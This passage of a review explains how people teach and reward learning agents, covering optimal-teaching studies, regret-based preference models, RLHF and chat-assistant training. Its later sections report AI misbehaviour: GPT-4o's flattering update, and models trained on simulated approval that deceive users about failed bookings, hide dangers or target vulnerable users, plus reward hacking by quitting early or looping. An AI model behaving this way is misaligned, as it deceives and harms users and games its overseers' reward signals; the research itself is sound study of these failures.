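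| Task | Optimal teachers, no advice | Optimal teachers, with advice | Uncertainty left, no advice | Uncertainty left, with advice | Uncertainty left by the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

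Five of the 40 people taught optimally without advice, and 17 did with it. The drop in uncertainty was statistically significant only in Task 2 (the paper's text names Task 3, but its test results indicate Task 2).

Counting optimal teachers is a harsh measure, since a start one square away from the best one may be nearly as good. In Task 2, three more of the people with advice chose starts whose routes passed through the crucial junction. But the gap is also large when measured by uncertainty. The average person without advice in Task 2 failed to rule out more than half of the possible weights, when one well-placed click would have ruled out all but 0.06%. Some people assumed that the longest path would teach the most, and others started very close to the goal. The participants also had an easier job than most trainers, who have to carry out the task themselves or judge each of the learner's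 moves.

### Good teaching for the wrong learner

Cakmak and Thomaz tested such advice in one-step tasks, where the learner only sorts examples into two categories. In their largest experiment, 160 people taught a program to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one. In one version, 16 features with two settings each gave 65,536 possible faces, but only the brows and mouth determined whether a face was angry.

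Four examples are enough to teach this. The teacher shows an angry face, then another with all 14 irrelevant features reversed, which proves that none of them matters. The last two examples are near misses, one with the wrong brows and one with the wrong mouth.

Of the 80 people without step-by-step instructions, 17 eventually gave enough examples to identify the target, one of them with the shortest possible sequence. With the instructions, 41 of 80 did, 17 of them with the shortest possible sequence. After as many examples as an optimal teacher would need, the learner classified 39% of faces correctly without the instructions and 82% with them. Even so, many people lost track of which features they had already changed.

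Without advice, people often changed one feature at a time. That would suit a human pupil, who might struggle to notice 14 changes at once, but this program detected them all. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore limit their conclusion to the learners they used and say the same examples may be optimal for another learner. The people who trained reward-maximising dogs also kept teaching in a way that didn't suit the learner.

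*How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) works through an example of a learner for which an apparently wasteful teaching habit makes sense. In the study, 31 people taught a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one. With the objects in order, two examples are enough to define the category, one from each side of the dividing line. People used about eight on average, and nobody began near the line. Twenty began with the most graspable object and six with the least. Most said they wanted to start with clear cases.

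This is a good strategy if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Suppose the robot considers ten features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks at random among all the dividing lines that fit the examples. Two examples lie a third of the scale apart, on average, on each of the nine irrelevant features, so the lines that fit on those features span 3 units in total. If the two examples are close together on the feature that matters, the lines that fit on it span much less, and the robot nearly always picks an irrelevant feature. If they are at opposite ends, those lines span 1 unit, and the robot picks the right feature one time in four. Khan and colleagues calculate that the best opening pair here is at about 0.94 and 0.06, and that later examples should move inwards as they eliminate the irrelevant features.

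They classed 14 of the 31 people as starting from the extremes and working inwards. But the robot in the experiment learned nothing and only followed movement with its gaze, so we can't tell whether people had a learner of this kind in mind or just found clear cases easier to talk about.

### Putting practice tasks in order

In a sequential task, a trainer can also decide what the learner should practise first. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) asked 80 online workers to design curricula that would prepare a virtual dog for the command "move the bag to the yellow room". The workers chose from 94 practice tasks, which combined different floor plans and commands but excluded the final command. A simulated trainer then rewarded and punished the dog, which used a version of SABL to work out both the goal and what the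 words meant. The researchers analysed each worker's first and last curricula, 160 in total.

With a simulated trainer that made no mistakes, these curricula reduced the total feedback the dog needed, including feedback during practice. Compared with practice tasks chosen at random, the human curricula reduced the feedback needed on the final task but increased the total. Length may explain part of both results, since people chose 3.4 practice tasks on average and the random curricula averaged 2.5. Longer random curricula also left less to learn in the final task.

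People did choose relevant practice. In 72.5% of their curricula, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or the yellow room, compared with 55.8% of the random ones. Curricula with this many relevant commands worked better than the rest. Peng and colleagues then changed the learner so that, on reaching the final task, it favoured interpretations involving whatever it had practised most. The change reduced the feedback the learner needed, though they tested it on the same curricula that had given them the idea. It relies only on teachers spending more time on what matters, which is a much weaker assumption than optimal teaching.

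### Training people to score like a reward function

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, applied the idea of optimal teaching to numerical rewards. Twenty novices used a slider to score eight movements of a robot arm, which had to learn to reach a point. The learner maximised the discounted total of the scores, and eight was the smallest number from which it could calculate its estimates. The correct score for a movement was

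−0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²)

with both lengths in millimetres. Suppose the arm is 30 mm from the target and moves 30 mm. The correct score is −18 whichever way it goes, even if it lands exactly on the target, while staying still scores −9. Reaching the target pays off only afterwards, because an arm that stays put loses another 9 on every step. Someone who treats the slider as a way to say "good move" would score the successful movement highest.

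Half of the novices practised with the correct score displayed next to their own, and half without it. Sun and colleagues report that this guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the practised skill and by 70% on a new one. The new skill, reaching a line instead of a point, had a similar scoring rule, so it is a limited test of whether the training carries over. The results suggest that people can learn to score like a reward function if someone who already knows the function shows them the correct scores.

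### Showing and doing

People do give some thought to what a learner needs to know. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. In the first experiment, 59 people walked to one of three goals on a grid. Someone who sets off to the right could be heading for the lower right corner, so a person whose goal is higher up can make that clearer by going up first. For two of the goals, people showing the task took the clearer route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it. The people showing the task did this even though arriving at the goal was enough to identify it.

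In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or lose them 2 points. Those showing the task wandered over several safe colours and sometimes looped across them, as if to point them out. They revisited a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program inferred the tile values more accurately from their demonstrations than from the others', even though it was built to interpret the behaviour of someone just doing the task.

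People teach on purpose, and this helps compared with not trying to teach. But they still took the less clear route about 40% of the time in the first experiment, and they were not compared with the best possible teacher.

### Which mistaken assumption is worse?

Ouyang and Frank (2017) point out in *Pedagogical learning* that examples chosen for teaching are most effective when the learner knows they were chosen for that purpose. A designer might therefore build a learner that expects deliberate teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019) ask in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* what happens if that expectation is wrong.

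Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and thinks it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden. A *literal* person, who is only doing the task, will use either surface equally often if both are allowed. A *pedagogic* person will always walk on the grass if it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. The robot then sees someone walk on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, the probability rises to 100%, because a pedagogic person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, based on a choice that was not meant to communicate anything.

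Milli and Dragan prove that the possible pairs always rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot.

The proof assumes that the person and the robot want the same outcome. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second, in which a pedagogic person teaches a literal robot. The second pair ranks above the third, in which both are literal, because the pedagogic person has improved on literal behaviour to help the literal robot. The third pair ranks above the fourth, in which a literal person teaches a pedagogic robot, because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

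This shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, but wrongly choosing it can still lose more points than wrongly choosing the pedagogic robot. Suppose a pedagogic person scores 100 with a pedagogic robot and 60 with a literal one, while a literal person scores 55 with a literal robot and 50 with a pedagogic one. Wrongly choosing the literal robot then loses 40 points, while wrongly choosing the pedagogic robot loses only 5. A designer who is fairly sure that people will teach well could therefore reasonably build the pedagogic robot.

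Evidence from real people supports that choice less. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, in which the robot had to infer which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was true. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model. The literal robot did slightly better with real people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

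One reason is that people varied. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group of teachers with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Real teachers must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one.

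A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's moves much better than either alone, but a robot that used this more accurate model of its teachers inferred the tile values no better. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to build simple learners that people find easy to teach.

Their experiment used demonstrations in one small grid, and it doesn't show that learners should ignore a teacher's intentions. The dogs that inferred the target policy from praise did well by assuming their trainers meant to communicate. The risk comes from also assuming that the trainer chose the best possible message, because the learner then treats every omission as deliberate, much as it might misread a trainer's silence.

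In the garden with the lawn, for example, a trainer who counts each lawn tile as 4 might start the dog in the bottom left corner and walk it round by the paving. A dog that learns only from the route rules out 1 but still considers both 2 and 4 possible. A dog that expects perfect teaching also reasons that a trainer with 4 in mind would have started in the middle of the lawn, so it wrongly concludes that the answer is 2. The next time it is in the middle of the lawn, it walks home across the grass.

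## Choosing between two clips: do people compare reward or regret?

Many researchers now show a person two short clips of a learner's behaviour and ask which is better. This is simpler than judging every step. The rest works as in Ji and Chen's method. A program fits a reward function to the choices, and a reinforcement learner maximises it. Developers of chat assistants use a version of this method.

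The usual formula for how people choose is the one Ji and Chen used. It assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip, so only the difference between the totals matters:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R is the sum of the rewards in a clip. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being chosen. Clip A's chance rises to 73% if its total is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The program isn't given these rewards, so it adjusts its estimates of them until the formula makes the observed choices as probable as possible.

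The formula assumes that a person chooses between two clips by comparing how much reward each contains. But the person may instead be judging how well the learner acted, which can lead to a different choice.

### Equal totals, opposite directions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare *regret*, which is how far a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting state. In a deterministic task, where an action in a given state always has the same result,

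regret = V*(start) − [R(clip) + V*(end)]

V* is the state value under the best policy. The part in brackets is the highest total the learner can still reach after what it did in the clip. The choice formula keeps its shape, but the clip with less regret is now the likelier choice:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(B) − regret(A)))

In this example, the dog on the garden path gets a reward of −1 per step. In clip A it walks from tile 2 to tile 4, and in clip B it walks from tile 3 back to tile 1.

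| | Clip A, towards the house | Clip B, away from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
| V* at the start | −3 | −2 |
| V* at the end | −1 | −4 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The summed-reward formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, while the regret formula gives clip A a 98% chance. Most people would presumably pick clip A. Ties like this are common in games such as chess, where the reward comes only at the end and nearly every short clip has the same total reward.

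The worse clip can even have the higher summed reward. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, so its total is 0. Another car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses some reward, so its total is lower than that of the car about to crash.

The reward and regret models agree if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of a deterministic task, because no reward remains after either clip. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the 2022 results when it simulates human choices between whole attempts instead of short clips.

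### Fifty people judge a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real choices by asking people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery van driving on a ten-by-ten grid. The van lost 1 point on each road square and 2 on each brick square. Coins added 1 point and roadblocks subtracted 1. The van gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ended the drive. The instructions gave these values in dollars, and people practised driving before judging any clips.

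Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded data from people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 choices by 50 people. The table shows each model's average prediction error on choices it had not been fitted to, and the corresponding probability per choice.

| Model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Equivalent probability given to the actual choice |
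| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted the choices better, though neither model predicted them well. Knox and colleagues also looked at pairs with the same difference in summed reward. Among these pairs, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more (rank correlations of at least 0.3), so something beyond summed reward influenced their choices.

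The researchers then used each model to learn a reward function from the choices, and worked out the best policy for it. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one, but the regret model's policies nearly always scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's learning. Without that batch, its policies did worse than driving at random.

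The study is good evidence that people consider where a clip leads, but weaker evidence that they judge the quality of decisions. The van's moves involved no chance, so a good decision always led to a good position. Someone who compared how good the van's final positions were, allowing for where it started, would therefore give the same answers as someone who compared the drivers' choices. Telling these two ways of judging apart requires a task that involves luck.

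### What unlimited choices would reveal

Knox and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer regret. They call a model *identifiable* if you could work out which policies are best from unlimited choices that follow the model and cover every pair of clips. They prove the regret model is identifiable. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the clips people rank highest show which actions are optimal in each state.

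The summed-reward model can fail this test in three ways. The first, which also affects Ji and Chen's comparisons, is that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length. If the dog earned +1 per step instead of −1, the predicted choices would be the same, but the dog should stay outside as long as possible. Regret doesn't have this problem, because changing the optimal behavior also changes which clips have zero regret.

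Comparing clips by total reward also fails when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, while a gamble is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The gamble is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize is only 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. Someone who compares totals without making mistakes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their choices don't show which action is better.

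When outcomes depend on chance, the regret of a clip is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, where V* and Q* are the state and action values under the best policy. This sum depends on the average value of each action, regardless of the outcome. With a prize of 11, the gamble has zero regret whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. With a prize of 9, the gamble has a regret of 0.5 in both cases.

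This second failure matters less if people make mistakes in the way the choice formula predicts. They would then choose a win of 11 over safety slightly more reliably than a win of 9. With enough data, the program could use that difference to recover the sizes of the rewards, but the mistakes wouldn't help with the added constant.

The third failure occurs with single-step clips. Their summed reward doesn't depend on the discount factor, so the choices can't be used to infer how much the person cares about the future.

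These proofs show how much choices of each kind would reveal, but they don't establish which kind people make. The regret model also requires people to recognise optimal behaviour, which can be difficult. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this, and deliberately used a driving task in which the best route is often hard to see. *SP3O* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes a model between the two, which takes account of a clip's prospects but requires less knowledge of how the task works.

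### When a program mistakes regret for reward

If people do compare regret, many programs wrongly assume that they compare summed reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked why these programs work so well anyway.

A step's advantage under the best policy is Q* − V*, and a clip's regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed. If people choose the clip with less regret, a program that fits a number to each step so that the totals explain their choices will learn this optimal advantage and treat it as a reward. For the dog, the optimal advantage is 0 for each step forward and −2 for each step back.

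These numbers are safe to use as a reward. The best action in every state earns exactly 0 and every other action earns less, so a policy can total at most 0, and only by always choosing the best actions. The dog loses 2 points for each round trip of pacing. This holds for any discount factor. Using these numbers as the reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, which Ng and colleagues had identified as especially easy to learn from. In simulations, Q-learning did learn faster from the optimal advantage than from the true reward.

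A program only estimates the optimal advantage, and choices between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point. Suppose the estimates are all 1.2 too high. A step forward now earns +1.2 and a step back −0.8, so each round trip earns +0.4 and an undiscounted reward maximiser paces back and forth forever. This positive reward cycle comes from a fitting error, not from a generous trainer. If the estimates are all too low, every loop loses points and the learner tries to end the task as soon as possible. That suits the dog, but a patrol robot that is supposed to keep going would also try to stop.

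Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated choices based on regret. In each of 1,080 runs, they compared a learner that maximised the estimates as rewards with one that took the action with the highest estimate. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the most rewarding loop's total correctly predicted which learner did better. In the remaining two, both learners did nearly as well as possible.

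A partial remedy is to add steps, each worth 0 by definition, to clips that end early. This gives the program a fixed zero to compare other steps with. In the simulations, it moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

Taking the action with the highest estimate avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change which is highest. It also makes the reinforcement learning stage unnecessary. But this method is justified only if people compare regret. If they compare summed reward, the estimates are ordinary rewards, and a learner that takes the action with the highest estimate considers only the immediate reward.

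### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go a step further and learn the policy itself from the choices, without estimating rewards or advantages. They assume a learner that gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied, as well as its reward. For such a learner, the optimal advantage of an action is directly tied to how often the best policy takes it:

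A*(s, a) = α × log π*(a | s)

Here π*(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. Substituting this into the regret formula leaves only the policy's probabilities. With α and the discount factor both at 1, the probability of choosing clip A is

(product of action probabilities in A) / (product in A + product in B)

Suppose a person prefers the clip of the dog taking two steps forward to the one of it taking two steps back. If the dog's policy steps forward half the time, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 50%. If the policy steps forward 90% of the time, the probability is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 99%. The program therefore makes stepping forward more likely. The zero point is no longer arbitrary, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

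Hejna and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy if it has unlimited choices that follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies explain the choices equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. The researchers therefore give the rejected clip less weight, which favours policies that stick to actions in the data.

They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using clips of 64 steps. When the learner received the positions of the arm and objects as numbers, and each clip appeared in only one comparison, their method beat the standard two-stage approach of fitting a reward and then maximising it in five of the six tasks. When the learner received images instead, with each clip still in only one comparison, the two performed about equally on most tasks. Their method took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 16.5 for the two-stage approach,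 and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million.

A program generated all the choices in these tests from regret, so the tests show that the method works if the regret model is true. Hejna and colleagues also used human choices about two simulated walking robots. The other methods in the table are the two-stage approach and Preference Transformer, whose rewards can depend on earlier steps in the clip.

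| Robot and data | Human choices | Contrastive Preference Learning | Two-stage approach | Preference Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, expert data | 100 | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 500 | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, expert data | 100 | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, replay data | 500 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

The results are mixed. The method scored poorly on the Walker replay data, and Hejna and colleagues suggest this was because one person made those choices using rules planned in advance, which may not have followed regret. That is plausible, but if so, the method's success depends on how the person chooses.

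### Changing how people choose

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, approached the mismatch from the other side. Instead of finding a model that fits people, they tried to get people to fit a model. They used the delivery van again and tried three interventions:

- displaying each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen
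- teaching people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it
- changing only the question.

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to compare summed reward, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage them to compare regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows the share of choices that matched the intended model, first without the intervention and then with it.

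| Intervention | People per group | Matched summed reward | Matched regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's choices matched regret 7 to 15 percentage points more often than summed reward in all four experiments, which supports the 2022 result. People who had learned to choose by regret also agreed with the rule more than those who had learned to choose by summed reward (6.3 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale).

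Displaying the numbers had large effects in both directions, and so did training people on the same game. But the training result is partly a test of following instructions, because the trained groups also got a question that named the quantity, such as which path had the highest "score so far". Training in regret didn't carry over to a new game. People in that group found it harder to concentrate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the calculation was too tiring. Rewording the question made a significant difference only for summed reward.

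The results of the smaller experiments are less certain than their significance tests suggest. Those tests treat each choice as an independent observation, although nine or ten people made all the choices in each group. The researchers also excluded many participants for poor comprehension or inattention, including 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

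Reward functions were usually better when people's choices matched the model. But people trained to compare summed reward did so, and the reward functions learned from their choices were still worse than the control group's. The researchers suspected the cause was the arbitrary constant, which the model can't determine from such choices even when people choose exactly as it assumes. The results improved when they added 50 simulated comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early.

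One follow-up added luck, which the 2022 study lacked. Its map had tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel was a good bet far from the destination and a bad bet near it. Regret depends on whether entering was a good bet, while the rival measure, the change in expected return, depends on where the van came out. Under the neutral question, 65.9% of choices matched regret and 67.8% matched the rival measure. This gives no sign that people set luck aside and judge the decision, but with only ten people per group, the result isn't conclusive.

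The attempts to influence people in this task also had little success. Asking about decision-making lowered the match with regret to 61.2%, though not significantly. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it instead made the choices fit the regret model significantly better.

### Regret compared with whose behaviour?

The regret model and COACH both use advantages, but COACH compares an action with what the learner usually does, while the regret model compares it with the best policy. The side path from tile 3 is an improvement for the wavering dog but not for the steady dog, while its regret is 1 for both. If people always judged by regret, their opinion of the side path wouldn't depend on the dog's habits.

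Choices between clips can hide this difference. If two clips start in the same state of a deterministic task, the value of the starting state cancels out, leaving only the reward in each clip and the value of its final state. Someone shown a step forward and a step onto the side path will choose the step forward under either model, whichever dog is walking. The choice doesn't show whether the person would have praised or scolded the side path on its own. The models differ only if the person expects the learner to act suboptimally afterward.

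People seem to consider what the learner is capable of. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. They propose replacing the best policy in the regret formula with the policy the person believes the learner will have after training. In a study, changing people's beliefs about the learner's abilities significantly changed the choices they made. Those beliefs should have made no difference if people always compared a clip with the best possible behaviour.

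Dandekar and colleagues also argue that people should account for the learner's limits. Someone who assumes perfect driving will choose the clip on the cliff road, and a learner trained on that choice may drive off the edge. In their simulations, choices that assumed a perfect learner often led to worse policies than choices based on more realistic beliefs.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a similar model, in which people add the reward so far to the reward they believe will follow. It shows that a program can infer people's goals from such choices even if those beliefs are wrong.

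Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, combine the two standards. They subtract the value of an action under the learner's actual behaviour from the value of the state under the best policy. If we ignore a term that keeps the learner close to its original behaviour, a step back from tile 3 has a regret of 2 for the steady dog but 4 for the wavering dog, which is likely to waver again. The researchers report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. This is evidence that the method trains language models well, but it doesn't directly test how people choose.

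## Ratings of chat assistants: what changes when the learner is a language model

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. A chat assistant is a language model that its developers have trained further so that people like its replies. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward function to people's choices between two replies, just as other programs fit one to people's choices between two clips.

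### From ratings to a fixed reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the steps:

1. Developers start with a model that has already learned from example replies. It writes two replies to each prompt (a user's request), and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to score replies so that the difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice.
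3. They fix the reward model and adjust the language model by reinforcement learning to get high scores.

A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, so it maximises

score − β × log(probability of the reply now / its probability at the start)

If β is 0.1 and training has made a reply 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.3.

Sophie's players and the virtual dogs' trainers watched one learner over time and reacted to each step. Chat raters usually see isolated pairs of replies and seldom know how the model behaved last month, so they can rarely praise it for improving.

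Raters' choices also stay in use after the model has changed, so the reward model has to score replies unlike any that the raters judged. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that most of the initial model's replies deserve low scores, which makes the reward model unreliable for the high-scoring replies that training pushes the learner towards. The learner can then raise its score without writing better replies, which researchers call overoptimisation. Deep TAMER and Deep COACH also reused old feedback, but their trainers were still there to correct the learner.

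### Why a single reply can't go in circles

In step 3, the prompt is the state, the whole reply is the action, and the episode ends with the reply. No reward comes later, so the action value Q is just the reply's score r. The state value V is the average score of the model's replies to that prompt, which gives

A(prompt, reply) = r(prompt, reply) − V(prompt)

Suppose three possible replies score 3, 2 and 1. If the model picks each equally often, the average score V is 2 and the advantages are +1, 0 and −1. If it later picks the best reply 90% of the time and the others 5% each, V is 2.85 and the advantages are +0.15, −0.85 and −1.85. The gaps between replies stay the same because reward and advantage differ only by a constant for each prompt, so a learner that maximises either one picks the same reply. The learner also can't get into a positive reward cycle, because it never returns to the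 prompt to collect more reward.

Choices between replies, like choices between clips, don't determine that constant, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also points out. With replies, though, the constant doesn't affect which one is best.

Knox and colleagues treat a whole reply as one action, even though the learner writes it token by token, because the person responds only to the finished reply. In the systems they discuss, the learner gets no reward from the reward model until the last token. The learner can still learn to pad its replies if the reward model wrongly scores long ones higher, but this doesn't require a loop.

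### Conversations and agent tasks

Most conversations have several turns, but Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar assistants treated each reply as a separate decision and did not explain why. This makes the assistant a myopic learner like TAMER. As with clips, treating replies separately is justified if raters compare regret, but if they compare reward, training leaves out whatever a reply leads to.

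Adding up ratings over a conversation would reward a chat assistant for prolonging it, the same problem that gave the dog a reason to stay outside. Suppose a complete answer earns +1 and the user leaves, while a pleasant but incomplete answer earns +0.5 and the user asks again. Three incomplete answers then earn +1.5, more than one complete answer.

The same problem can arise with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through many actions, such as editing code or operating a phone. One solution is to score each step by the progress it makes. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) builds on the potentials of Ng and colleagues and scores a step in a reasoning problem by how much it changes the chance that a separate "prover" policy will eventually succeed. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 70% earns +0.3, and a step that undoes this earns −0.3. Rewarding the chance itself would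 give credit for trivial steps, because a strong prover can succeed after almost any step. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies a related idea to agents, combining each step's chance of success with the progress between steps.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent whose attempts receive the score

0.5 × (sub-goals reached / sub-goals needed) + 0.5 × (sub-goals needed / steps taken)

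An agent that reaches all four sub-goals scores 1 if it takes four steps and 0.75 if it takes eight. But it can score higher by quitting early. If it stops after two steps with one sub-goal done, it scores 0.125 + 1 = 1.125, unless the designers cap the second term or require success. Another language model judges the agent and also rates every step as necessary (+1), useless but harmless (0) or off course (−1). These methods get their step scores from programs, so they avoid the habits of human trainers without having to interpret them.

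### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable replies. It believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

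The weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.70 to 0.58. If they count for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.55.

OpenAI's own tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The measures in that trial included thumbs ratings, so OpenAI partly judged the update by the same signal that had trained it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version.

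This account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users come to regret, but the model would still be maximising a form of approval.

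### Training on approval alone

Experiments from the previous year had shown how far a model might go to get approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they made highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely.

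| Setting | Turns | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-like talk | 1 | Encourage harmful wishes, such as drug use or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | 2 | Claim the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the model learned to target vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of users, and it behaved properly with the rest. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language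 often showed no change.

Two of the four settings lasted only one turn, so a learner that can't form a positive reward cycle can still exploit the person who rates it. However, Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the results don't show how often real users would reward such replies.

These experiments and the GPT-4o case show the harm that maximising approval can do. They don't test whether ratings depend on the learner's policy, which the dog experiment behind COACH did test. The simulated users followed fixed instructions, and OpenAI didn't report whether users judged the same reply differently as the model changed.

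### Do raters' standards shift?

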